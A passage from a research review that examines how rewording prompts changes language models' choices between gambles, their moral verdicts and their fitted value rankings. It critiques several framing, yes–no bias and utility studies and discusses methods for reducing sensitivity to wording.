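Even with the gaps filled in, the wording could affect which choice is rational, because whether B is dangerous depends on how other people vote. A voter may assume that everyone has read the same text. If that text makes B sound like the natural choice for the group, the voter has reason to expect more votes for B, which makes B less risky. Two voters who read different descriptions could therefore agree on all the rules and still rationally choose differently. An experimenter could avoid this by stating how many of the others have chosen B, or by telling the model that the other voters read a different description.

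### Emotional stories in decisions governed by rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, report that emotional stories had almost no effect on models' decisions. Six models decided grade appeals, loan applications and the priority of emergency patients under explicit rules. Each case included either an emotional personal story or a neutral passage of about the same length. For example, a loan applicant might describe hardship that the rules treated as irrelevant. Across 12,113 responses, the rate of favourable decisions differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two conditions, with a confidence interval from −2.3 to 2.1.

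When Chun and Elkins changed the evidence so that the rules required a different decision, the models responded correctly 84.4 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply giving fixed answers. The researchers also tested three models without the instruction to ignore the story. The difference was 2.7 points, and its confidence interval still included zero.

A hardship story adds information about the applicant, so it is not a redescription of the case. A model can ignore the story, as the rules require, and still respond differently to "repaid 90% of past loans" and "defaulted on 10% of past loans". The experiment shows that these models could apply a rule without being distracted, which is a separate ability from description invariance.

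Chun and Elkins also describe the models as 110 to 300 times more resistant to framing than people. They took the human figures from earlier research on other tasks rather than testing people on these cases. The ratio divides those figures by an effect that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a small change in that effect would change the ratio greatly.

### What accounts for the different results

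Training to reason explains part of the pattern. In an exploratory comparison, Wang and Zhang separated answers with a visible reasoning trace from those without one. The share choosing B rose from 0.3 per cent under the individual prompt to 25.4 per cent under the group prompt in answers with a trace, and from 5.4 to 81.1 per cent in answers without one. Different models may have produced the two sets of answers, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

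A reasoning model can still be sensitive to wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs to Ge and colleagues' reasoning cluster, yet its advice changed in 32.56 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons. GPT-5's advice changed in 33.40 per cent, slightly more than GPT-4.1-mini's 29.17 per cent. Gemini's rate was only 14.1 per cent in the smaller test with conversational prompts, so a model's score also depends on the style of the prompt and the situations in the sample.

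The type of task seems to matter more. Wording has more opportunity to influence an answer when the facts in the prompt don't determine it. In each of Ge and colleagues' pairs, one gamble has the higher expected payoff, so a model that calculates can reach the same answer in either order. Chun and Elkins's rules also determine the answer in each case. But a model can't calculate whether to recommend the startup, because the prompt doesn't give the size of the possible gain or loss. In half of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, the two options have exactly equal expected outcomes, and in the others the gamble's chance of success is given only as a range.

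*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that models' choices differed sharply depending on whether the same gambles were presented as stories or as mathematics. Payne gave five models stories with three options that had equal expected values but different risks. In one story, about a coach with two minutes left in a championship game, the models chose the riskiest tactic 86 per cent of the time when the team was 15 points behind, and the safest 89 per cent of the time when the game was tied. The two reasoning models shifted about as much as the others. When Payne put the same probabilities and payoffs in purely mathematical terms, the two models he tested, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, answered every time that they were indifferent.

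Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories. That goes too far for this example, because being 15 points behind is different from being level, and half a point is of little use to a team about to lose by 15. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for taking the risk. The mathematical version left out the 15-point deficit that justified the risk, so the models could have been right to respond differently.

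How much change an experimenter finds also depends on which answers the model can give. Suppose a model's inclination to recommend an action runs from 0 to 100, and the loss wording always lowers it by 10. The model answers "yes" above 65, "no" below 35 and "uncertain" in between. If the inclinations are spread evenly, 20 per cent of answers will change, all of them to or from "uncertain". If the model could answer only "yes" or "no", with a cutoff at 50, the same shift would change only 10 per cent of answers, all of them reversals from "yes" to "no". The rare reversals in Zhang and colleagues' data are therefore compatible with a moderate influence on nearly every answer. Answer words can also introduce a yes–no bias, a tendency to favour one word whichever verdict it expresses.

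### Whether models recognise the experiment

Language models have probably been trained on many accounts of the disease problem and its usual results. A model could therefore reproduce the human pattern because it recognises the experiment, rather than because the wording affects how it values the options. Chandramouli and Gernand found weak evidence of this. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could open cards, most of their remaining gap came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. Without the outbreak scenario, GPT-4.1's gap was at most 1 point and GPT-4o's at most 3. But the outbreak scenario was also the only one that mentioned people dying, which could have influenced the models whether or not the scenario was in their training data.

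*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested recognition more directly with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Some prompts told the model which psychological experiment it was taking part in, while others presented the same task as routine. Bose also compared the classic disease problem with invented scenarios of the same structure. The framing effect was close to zero when the prompt did not name the experiment, but when it did, the gap in safe choices was 62 points on the classic problem and 79 points on the invented scenarios.

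Since the effect was larger on the invented scenarios, the model can't have been merely repeating memorised answers to the disease problem. It may have learned the usual result of framing experiments and applied it to new material. Mentioning a study of framing in the prompt might also have worked as an instruction, by implying that the frame should matter. Bose tested only one model on framing, so other models might show the effect without such a prompt.

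Recognition alone doesn't explain the results of the other experiments. Zhang and colleagues wrote new situations and presented them as ordinary requests for advice, and the models still changed a third of their recommendations. But Chandramouli and Gernand's system message told the models they were participating in a decision-making study, which might have been enough of a cue for some. Repeating the card experiment without that sentence, and with complete descriptions of both options, would show how much of the gap depends on each.

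## Language models' moral verdicts and value rankings when questions are reworded

Experimenters usually collect a model's moral verdict as a single word, such as "yes" or "no". A consistent judge who says "yes" to a question must say "no" to its opposite, so a model that merely favours one of the two words will contradict itself, whatever the case. Choices between gambles do not have this problem.

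404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of one choice worded two ways. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you would leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you would stay in the meeting rather than help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent because it rejects both leaving and staying.

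### Inaction and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that chatbots tend to answer in this way. They first gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes 13 as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine set a person's own interest against a group's, as when people have to save water in a drought.

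In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In questions with an altruistic option, people chose it about half the time, whether or not it required action. According to 404 Media, the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it only required carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps others.

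This preference for inaction doesn't violate description invariance. Quitting a job and staying in it are different acts, and a judge who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it has a reason to treat acts and omissions differently. The preference could still lead to poor advice, since it would tend to favor whatever the user is already doing.

The yes–no bias is closer to a violation of description invariance. In a second study, with 474 people (490 in the preprint), the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that the same course of action was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer. Most of the models leaned towards "no" (GPT-4o was the exception in the preprint), so their advice changed with the wording, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers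 whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

Whether two "no" answers contradict each other depends on the questions:

| Pair of questions | Can "no" to both be consistent? |
|---|---|
| Do you leave the meeting? / Do you stay in it? | No, because there is no third option |
| Do you approve? / Do you oppose? | Yes, for someone who is neutral |
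| Was I wrong to do it? / Would I have been wrong not to? | Yes, for someone who thinks either course was acceptable |

404 Media describes the Reddit questions as having roughly the third form. If so, a model could answer "no" to both because it judges either course acceptable. But people given the same questions showed only a small gap, so this explains the models' larger gaps only if the models were much more likely than people to judge both courses acceptable.

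In a final study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had tuned to work as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. Neither the untuned version nor Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed either bias. This is good evidence that chatbot tuning introduced the biases in Llama, since the three versions share the same initial training. The evidence is weaker for the other companies' models, because the researchers did not compare untuned versions of them.

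### Separating the word from the verdict

A model's "no" may reflect its verdict, a bias toward the word or a bias toward the word's position in the prompt. Reversing the question changes several of these at once, so it can reveal a contradiction without showing its cause. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers.

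Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the possible causes by varying each one independently. Take the dilemma about assisted suicide. Huang's method asks "Do you approve?" in some prompts and "Do you oppose?" in others, and ends each prompt with either "yes or no" or "no or yes". Suppose a model's answers favour allowing the suicide at these invented rates:

| Question | "Yes" printed first | "No" printed first |
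|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? ("yes" favours allowing it) | 20% | 30% |
| Do you oppose? ("no" favours allowing it) | 90% | 80% |

When "yes" comes first, support for allowing the suicide is 70 points lower if the model must express it with "yes" rather than "no". When "no" comes first, it is 50 points lower. The average of these differences, 60 points, is the model's bias towards the word "no", and half the gap between them, 10 points, is its bias towards the option printed last. Support averages 55 per cent across the four combinations of wording and order. This is the best estimate of the model's verdict, because each word and each position stands for allowing the suicide in half of the combinations.

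The word "yes" still has two roles, since it is a particular word and it also affirms the question. Huang therefore replaces the words with letters. Half the prompts use A for yes and B for no, and the other half reverse them. Combined with the two questions and the two printed orders, this gives eight versions of each dilemma. Let p be the share of runs in which the model affirms that it approves, and q the share in which it affirms that it opposes. Then

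verdict attachment = p + q − 1.

For a consistent model that always takes a side, p and q add up to 1 and the attachment is 0. The attachment is 1 for a model that affirms everything and −1 for one that denies everything.

Huang ran 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning he requested. His main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to discuss the other two, which were about veterinary care. The uncertainty depends much more on the number of dilemmas than on the number of trials, since repeating a question reveals little about how a model would answer a different one. After a correction for the many comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed at least one bias of more than 0.05.

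Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias on the ordinary test. When "yes" came first, its rates of saying that it approved and that it opposed added up to only 9 per cent, a score of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position. Neutrality could also lead a model to deny both approving and opposing, but it doesn't explain the result well, because the attachment was indistinguishable from zero (+0.04) when letters replaced the words. The size of the bias is less certain than its direction, because Huang could score only 43 per cent of the planned sets of yes–no answers from this model.

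GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost free of bias on the ordinary test, scoring −0.08 with "yes" first and −0.03 after balancing the order. When it answered with letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the highest in the study. Huang's averages imply that with letters it affirmed approving in about 57 per cent of runs and opposing in about 85 per cent, a total of 142 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent when it answered "yes" or "no".

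Huang correctly concludes that a model can pass a test that misses its largest bias, but the figures allow two explanations. The model might always favour the affirmative verdict, with a bias against the word "yes" cancelling this out in the ordinary test, or it might favour that verdict only when letters stand for the answers. Other pairs of labels also produced the preference, with scores between +0.16 and +0.42, so it isn't specific to A and B, but it does depend on how the question is worded. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the +0.42 fell to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in the ordinary test.

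The models may still have measurable moral views despite these biases. Huang also asked them to rate each course of action on numerical scales, with 24 variations in the scales' range, wording and direction. Scores for a dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions, on an axis from −1 to 1. In a third method, the models described what they would do in their own words, and other models classified the answers. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions.

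That high figure applies only to the classification. Across configurations, the median correlation between the free-text decisions and the numerical ratings was 0.87. The two methods therefore ranked the dilemmas similarly, but one could still favour action more than the other throughout.

Bias in the answer format matters most where the model is almost undecided. Huang represents this with

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s),

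where p₊ and p₋ are the rates of favouring an action when the bias works for it and against it. θ is the model's rating of the action, m is the strength of the bias, s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to favouring as θ rises, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. At θ = 0 the two rates are 73 and 27 per cent, a gap of 46 points. At θ = 0.8 they are 99 and 95 per cent. An experimenter who used only easy cases would therefore find little bias in a very susceptible model.

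### "Should" and "should not"

Negation is another way to reverse a question. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models on 14 scenarios from medicine, finance, business, education, science, war and law. They worded a proposed decision in four ways and asked the model to think about the ethics and then agree or disagree. In a scenario about stealing to pay for medical care, one version might be that the characters should rob a store, and another that they should not.

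Agreement means opposite things for these two sentences, so Elkins and Chun first convert every answer into support for the action or opposition to it. They call this step logical polarity normalization:

| Form of the proposed decision | "Agree" counts as | "Disagree" counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Should do the action | Support | Opposition |
| Should not do the action | Opposition | Support |
| Achieve the goal even if it means the action | Support | Opposition |
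| Do not achieve the goal if it means the action | Opposition | Support |

They ran each version 30 times and calculated the rate of support. Their syntactic variation index is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest. For example, rates of 20, 50, 30 and 60 per cent give an index of 0.40. A model that always supports the action or always opposes it scores 0.

Across 39,975 decisions, the mean index was 0.52. It was 0.81 for the small open models and 0.36 for commercial models from both the United States and China. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 1.00. The index is biased upward, because the highest and lowest of four samples will differ by chance. If a model's true rate were 50 per cent under every wording, the index would still average about 0.19 with 30 runs. But chance can't explain most of the effect. In a smaller test with random sampling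 turned off, the mean index rose from 0.67 to 0.80, although not by a statistically significant amount.

The average rates of support show where the variation came from:

| Form | Chinese commercial | US commercial | Small open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| Should not | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| Goal even if action | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| Not goal if action | 49% | 61% | 97% |

Elkins and Chun conclude that the small models respond to a phrase such as "rob the store" and miss the "not", so that they effectively endorse robbery. A less alarming possible explanation is that the models simply tended to disagree, which would be another form of yes–no bias. In their unconverted answers, they disagreed with "should not" 80 per cent of the time, but also with "should" 71 per cent of the time. These figures fit either explanation. The scenarios in which a model agrees that the characters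 should act could help distinguish the two. A model that misses the "not" would also agree that they should not act, whereas one that tends to disagree would reject the negated sentence.

Some of the variation may not be inconsistent. Someone who thinks it is permissible either to reveal information or to withhold it can deny both that a person should reveal it and that they should not. The conversion would count this respondent as opposing the action under one wording and supporting it under the other. The sentences about goals are even less equivalent. A judge might think the characters shouldn't rob the store, but that if they do, they should use the money for the treatment. That judge would reject "do not achieve the goal if it means the action" without supporting the robbery. Elkins and Chun assume that the forms are equivalent because each action is a means to its goal.

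The first two rows therefore give the fairest comparison. The gap between them is 51 points for the small open models, 15 for the US commercial models and 4 for the Chinese ones. Opposite changes in different models and scenarios can cancel out in these averages, but they suggest that the overall index of 0.52 overstates the effect of plain negation on commercial models. Elkins and Chun attribute the commercial models' advantage to companies' alignment efforts. The open models were all small, so their size could be at least part of the reason.

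### Rewriting real disputes

Short dilemmas leave out most of what people say when they ask for advice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 disputes posted on "Am I the Asshole?" between January and March 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each decided whether the narrator, the other person, everybody or nobody was at fault, or asked for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts.

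| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, on repeated runs | 8.3% |
| Surface edits, such as a different time of day or an irrelevant extra sentence | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remarks, such as "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |

The surface edits had no detectable effect beyond ordinary variation between runs. They also differ slightly from redescriptions, because they add, remove or change a detail that shouldn't matter morally.

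The persuasive remarks add information, so a changed verdict may be correct. A narrator who admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gives a reason to blame them more. Other remarks add much less. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious, and asked whether he was wrong. Three of the four models at first found nobody at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him, although the new sentence shows only something about his attitude and nothing new about what he did. Across all the disputes, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

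The changes in point of view are the best evidence of sensitivity to wording in this experiment, because they were meant to keep all the facts. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, and a different first-person version changed 21.3 per cent. But both versions also removed the forum's own language, and the first-person one ended with "Am I at fault?", so the models may have responded partly to a different question. The third-person version also hides that the narrator is a party to the dispute, which a careful judge might consider when deciding how far to trust the story.

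The instructions about how to answer also affected the verdicts. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system message, a separate text that sets up the conversation, changed 22.5 per cent. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave no instructions and classified the free-form replies, 55 per cent differed from the original verdict. Some of that difference must come from the classification, because two people who classified a sample of the replies agreed on only 66 per cent.

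Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the answer format matters more than anything else they varied. Their comparison overstates this because the format test used a different mixture of disputes from the test of the other changes. In the full set, used for the other changes, more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts rarely changed. The format test used equal numbers of disputes from each of four verdict categories, so a much larger share of its disputes were ones where verdicts change easily. A fair comparison would apply the format changes and the other changes to the same posts.

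### Whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian

These effects can lead researchers to misread a model's moral outlook. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o; that is, it was more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the prompt. The original prompt named the trolley problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" In one variant he described the case in full, and in another he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. He made the same changes to the case of pushing a man off a footbridge. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers over 100 runs.

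| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: permissible | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o said "yes" to pulling the lever in only 14 per cent of its replies to the request for advice, mostly because 69 per cent of those replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. When it did answer, it said "yes" about as often as "no". With either of the other prompts, it almost always approved. The apparent moral difference between the models was mostly a difference in how willing they were to give advice.

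In the footbridge case, the reasoning models approved more often than GPT-4o, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the prompt. o3-mini refused 86 per cent of the original requests, so its 2 per cent approval rate is weak evidence about its view of pushing. GPT-4o-mini's 92 per cent approval rate may not reflect a view about pushing, because in the trolley case it answered "yes" even to a prompt that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

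Himmelreich treats the prompts as equivalent, but whether someone should push and whether pushing is permissible are different questions. A person who thinks pushing is permissible but not required may answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The full description also includes facts that the model has to recall when given the original prompt. The results still undermine the original conclusion, because one prompt can't establish a model's general moral outlook if a reasonable variation produces a different one.

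The same prompt can also give different results on different days. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question in 30 per cent of 1,000 runs on 5 March and in 14 per cent of 100 runs on 14 March, although its version number had not changed. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Huang found a similar change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August, when one measure of its order bias fell by about half but its gap between "approve" and "oppose" did not change. An experimenter who tests one wording in June and another in August could therefore mistake a change in the service for an effect of wording.

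Reasoning had mixed effects on consistency in these studies. Sonnet 4.5's bias on Huang's ordinary test shrank by 0.70 with reasoning, and Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. In Elkins and Chun's audit, Grok 4.1 had a mean index of 0.23 with reasoning and 0.48 without it, but other families improved less, and results worsened in some scenarios. Four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the answer format changed. In their recorded reasoning, these models rechecked their conclusions most often in the disputes where their verdicts were least stable, probably because those disputes were the hardest to judge.

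### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Some researchers try to measure what a model values in general, rather than its verdict on one case. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, with no option to decline. The researchers then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would account for the choices.

Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for choices that vary from run to run. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

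P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the observed choice rates as closely as possible. Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. If a model chooses x over y in 84 per cent of runs and y over z in 69 per cent, the utilities are about 1 apart and 0.5 apart. The difference between x and z should then be 1.5, and the model should choose x over z in 93 per cent of runs. If it chose x only half the time, no set of utilities with these variances would fit all three rates.

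Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and took this as evidence that coherent values emerge as models grow. They also used the utility functions to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model values as much as one life in another.

A good fit shows that a model's choices among a given list of descriptions are consistent, but not that the model would make the same choices if the list were reworded. The method assigns a utility to each description, so two descriptions of the same outcome can receive different utilities without worsening the fit. A model could therefore rank outcomes coherently under one wording and just as coherently in the opposite order under another.

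Models have valued the lives of "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" differently, although both terms refer to roughly the same people. A listener can learn something about a speaker's politics from the choice of term, but nothing about what those people would lose if they died, so the term gives no reason to save more of them under one name than under the other. Unless the model takes the terms to cover different groups, valuing them differently is a much clearer violation of description invariance than most of the changed verdicts above.

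A replication comment on the study raised a different problem with the questions. Its author found weaker preferences when the prompt made opportunity costs explicit by stating what the model would give up with each choice. "Ten people in country X are saved" doesn't say what happens to the people in the other option. A model might treat the two options as separate pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. If the prompt adds that choosing one group means letting the other die, the model has to compare the groups directly. The explicit version supplies information that the short one leaves out, so a change in preferences between them needn't violate invariance. But the omission makes the short version a poor basis for claims about whose life a model would sacrifice.

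The strength of a fitted preference is also easy to misread, because the method infers large differences in utility from choices that rarely vary. A model that slightly prefers one outcome but picks it every time gets the same result as one that strongly prefers it.

Exchange rates are more fragile still. Suppose the utility of saving N people from a group is a × ln N + b, where b depends on the group and a is the same for all groups. One person from group X then has the same utility as

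N = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a)

people from group Y. If a is 0.5 and a change of wording raises b for group X by 0.5, the exchange rate is multiplied by e, or about 2.7. If the wording raises b by 1, the rate is multiplied by about 7.4. A modest effect of wording on the choices can thus turn into a startling change in the number of lives that a model seems willing to trade.

A coherent set of answers is therefore not enough to show that a model holds a stable value. Anyone who claims that a model values one group's lives above another's should refit the utilities with different names for the groups, explicit consequences and different answer labels, and check that the preference remains. Huang's results suggest that some preferences would persist, since the models tested ranked moral dilemmas in much the same order whether they gave ratings or wrote freely. The direction of a strong preference is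 more likely to persist than its size, and a preference between two nearly equal options may be little more than a response to the prompt.

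## Methods for making language models less sensitive to wording

Developers can try to reduce sensitivity to wording by changing the prompt before the model reads it, combining several answers, or altering the model itself. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to make choices between gambles more consistent, but other methods target wording directly. A lower rate of changed answers doesn't show that a method works, because a model that answered "uncertain" to every request for advice would never change its recommendation. A useful method also has to let the model change its answer when the facts change, and has to work on wordings that nobody tried during development.

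### Restating the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on the 32 situations they had rewritten in a conversational style. Before the model saw a request, they replaced the sentence about the chances with one that gave both probabilities. For the startup, the gain and loss versions both became a statement that the probability of a positive outcome was 60 per cent and of no positive outcome 40 per cent. Recommendations then differed between the two wordings in 6.68 per cent of comparisons, down from 34.20 per cent. The models also rated the risk of each action on a five-point scale, and the gap between ratings under the two wordings fell from 0.36 points to almost nothing.

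The remaining 6.68 per cent is about what chance would produce, since runs with the same wording had disagreed in 7.12 per cent of comparisons. This is expected because the gain and loss versions are the same text once the sentence is restated, so the experiment compares repeated runs of one prompt. The method makes the advice uniform by removing the difference in wording, but the models are as sensitive to wording as before. If the standard sentence had mentioned the 40 per cent first, the advice might have been different but just as uniform. Zhang and colleagues point out that stable advice can still be bad.

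The method also requires someone to know in advance which descriptions are equivalent. A program can convert a percentage to its complement by subtracting it from 100, but it has more trouble with a user who writes that the startup "will probably flop". No calculation shows whether "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" cover the same people, so somebody has to decide that and choose the standard term. Restating can also delete information, such as the worry that a user's mention of failure may reveal.

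Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to do the conversion themselves, instructing them to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the request was phrased positively or negatively. This could in principle work for equivalences that nobody had listed, but it removed only about a third of the changes in recommendations, which still differed in 22.83 per cent of comparisons.

### Averaging over rewordings

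Instead of picking one standard wording, a developer can ask the question in several ways and combine the answers. If the set contains as many wordings that push the model one way as the other, the pushes may cancel out. Suppose a model chooses the certain programme in the disease problem at these invented rates:

| Pair of wordings | Gain wording | Loss wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "saved" / "die" | 90% | 30% | 60% |
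| "survive" / "do not survive" | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| "live" / "are lost" | 100% | 20% | 60% |

In every row, the model usually takes the certain programme under one wording and usually gambles under the other. On average, it chooses the certain programme 60 per cent of the time, both within each pair and across the whole set. A researcher who saw only these averages would report a mild, steady preference for the certain programme. The average would be 50 per cent both for a model that always took the certain programme under the gain wording and always gambled under the loss wording, and for a model that chose at random with equal odds.

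The average is still useful to a researcher who wants to separate a model's leaning from the effect of the wording, or to a developer who needs one decision for all users. But it depends on the choice of wordings. Adding "live" to the first pair raises the average to 73 per cent, while adding "are lost" instead lowers it to 47 per cent and reverses the decision. A majority vote discards even more information, because it counts each gain wording only as a vote for the certain programme and each loss wording only as a vote for the gamble, so the six wordings tie.

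*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested averaging on models that score how well a robot's movements carry out a written instruction. For each paraphrase of an instruction, a program generated five more, and the score was the average over those variants. This required several queries per score and only partly reduced the inconsistency. One likely reason is that each paraphrase had its own set of variants, so two users who worded a task differently got averages over different sets. A single fixed set would give both users the same score, but the system would first have to recognise that they were asking for the same thing.

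### Having the model revise its answer

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, have the model find the alternative wording itself. Their aim is to reduce social stereotypes in its answers, and the procedure takes four calls to the model:

1. The model answers the question as the user asked it.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing, positive instead of negative or the reverse.
3. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently.
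4. It revises its first answer in line with the guideline.

To measure the effect, they subtract a model's average bias on negatively framed prompts from its average bias on positively framed ones:

framing disparity = B(positive prompts) − B(negative prompts).

A model's average bias can hide a large effect of framing. On questions about disability, one small Llama model scored −13.3 under positive framing, meaning its answers went against the stereotype, and 28.1 under negative framing. Its average bias was a modest 7.4, but the disparity, the positive score minus the negative one, was −41.4.

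On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, DeFrame reduced the disparity by an average of 92 per cent and the bias by an average of 93 per cent across eight models. The test used questions that didn't give enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something, so the correct choice was always "Unknown". A model that always answered "Unknown" would therefore show no disparity and no bias. Testing on BBQ's other questions, which supply the missing information, would show whether the revised answers still use it.

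A second test, with prompts that invite stereotyped or harmful replies, gave a less impressive result. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful replies fell from 4.7 to 1.7 per cent, and the disparity between positive and negative framing fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. These figures imply that the share fell from 6.3 to 2.6 per cent under positive framing and from 3.2 to 0.9 per cent under negative framing. The gap narrowed because harmful replies became rarer under both framings, but positive framing was about twice as likely to produce one before the revision and almost three times as likely afterwards.

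Simply asking for a revision also produced much of the benefit. When Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time, a plain revision reduced the same model's bias on the disability questions from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full procedure reduced it to 0.2. Rewriting the question greatly changed the disparity for disability but hardly changed it for gender or race.

DeFrame can handle questions its designers never saw because the model writes its own alternatives. But the model may write an alternative that isn't equivalent. For example, Lim and colleagues pair "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", and somebody could accept one claim and reject the other. A guideline that made the model treat such claims alike would remove a difference that matters.

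### Steering the model's internal state

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, worked on the model's internal calculations instead. They first built a benchmark called FRAGILE from 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. Each scenario offers two options. Language models rewrote the scenarios with three kinds of framing:

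- *Value-tinted narration* retells the situation so that it draws attention to a value, such as security, that favours the option the model had rejected.
- *Temporal slice* describes the rejected option in terms of the near future and the chosen one in terms of the distant future.
- *Narrative vividness* turns the rejected option into an immediate action scene.

The table shows the share of choices that changed, averaged over versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. VALIGN is Hwang and colleagues' method for reducing these changes. The last column shows a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the rewrites preserved the facts.

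| Framing | Ordinary paraphrase | Framed | Framed, with VALIGN | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 20.3% | 41.1% | 25.6% | 4.4 |
| Temporal slice | 19.7% | 30.4% | 16.5% | 4.9 |
| Narrative vividness | 14.6% | 13.3% | 10.4% | 4.9 |

Vivid wording changed no more choices than an ordinary paraphrase did. The other two framings changed more choices, but their rewrites preserved the facts less well than the ratings suggest. The rating model was told to treat a shift in time as framing, not a change of fact. One rewrite with full marks turned a proposal to fund a community's "immediate needs" into one to fund its "enduring needs", which could mean spending the money on different things. Another described the sacrifice of a child as the only way to prevent a disaster, although the original had not ruled out other ways. A model that changed its choice in these cases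 may have been right to do so.

VALIGN leaves the model's parameters alone and adjusts its hidden state, the long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. The developers ask the model which values guide its decisions and extract from its hidden state a direction w that represents them. They then compare hidden states for framed and unframed versions of the same scenarios, and find the four directions v₁ to v₄ along which temporal and vivid framing move the state most. For each new question, they add an instruction to rely on core values, shift the hidden state h towards w, and remove whatever lies along the four directions:

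h\* = h + αw

h′ = h\* − Σ (h\* · vᵢ) vᵢ,

where α sets the size of the shift.

With value-tinted narration, VALIGN reduced the share of changed choices from 39.9 to 12.8 per cent for Llama but only from 36.3 to 31.5 per cent for Mistral. The developers had not used this framing to find the four directions, so the Llama result is some evidence that the method carries over to other kinds of framing.

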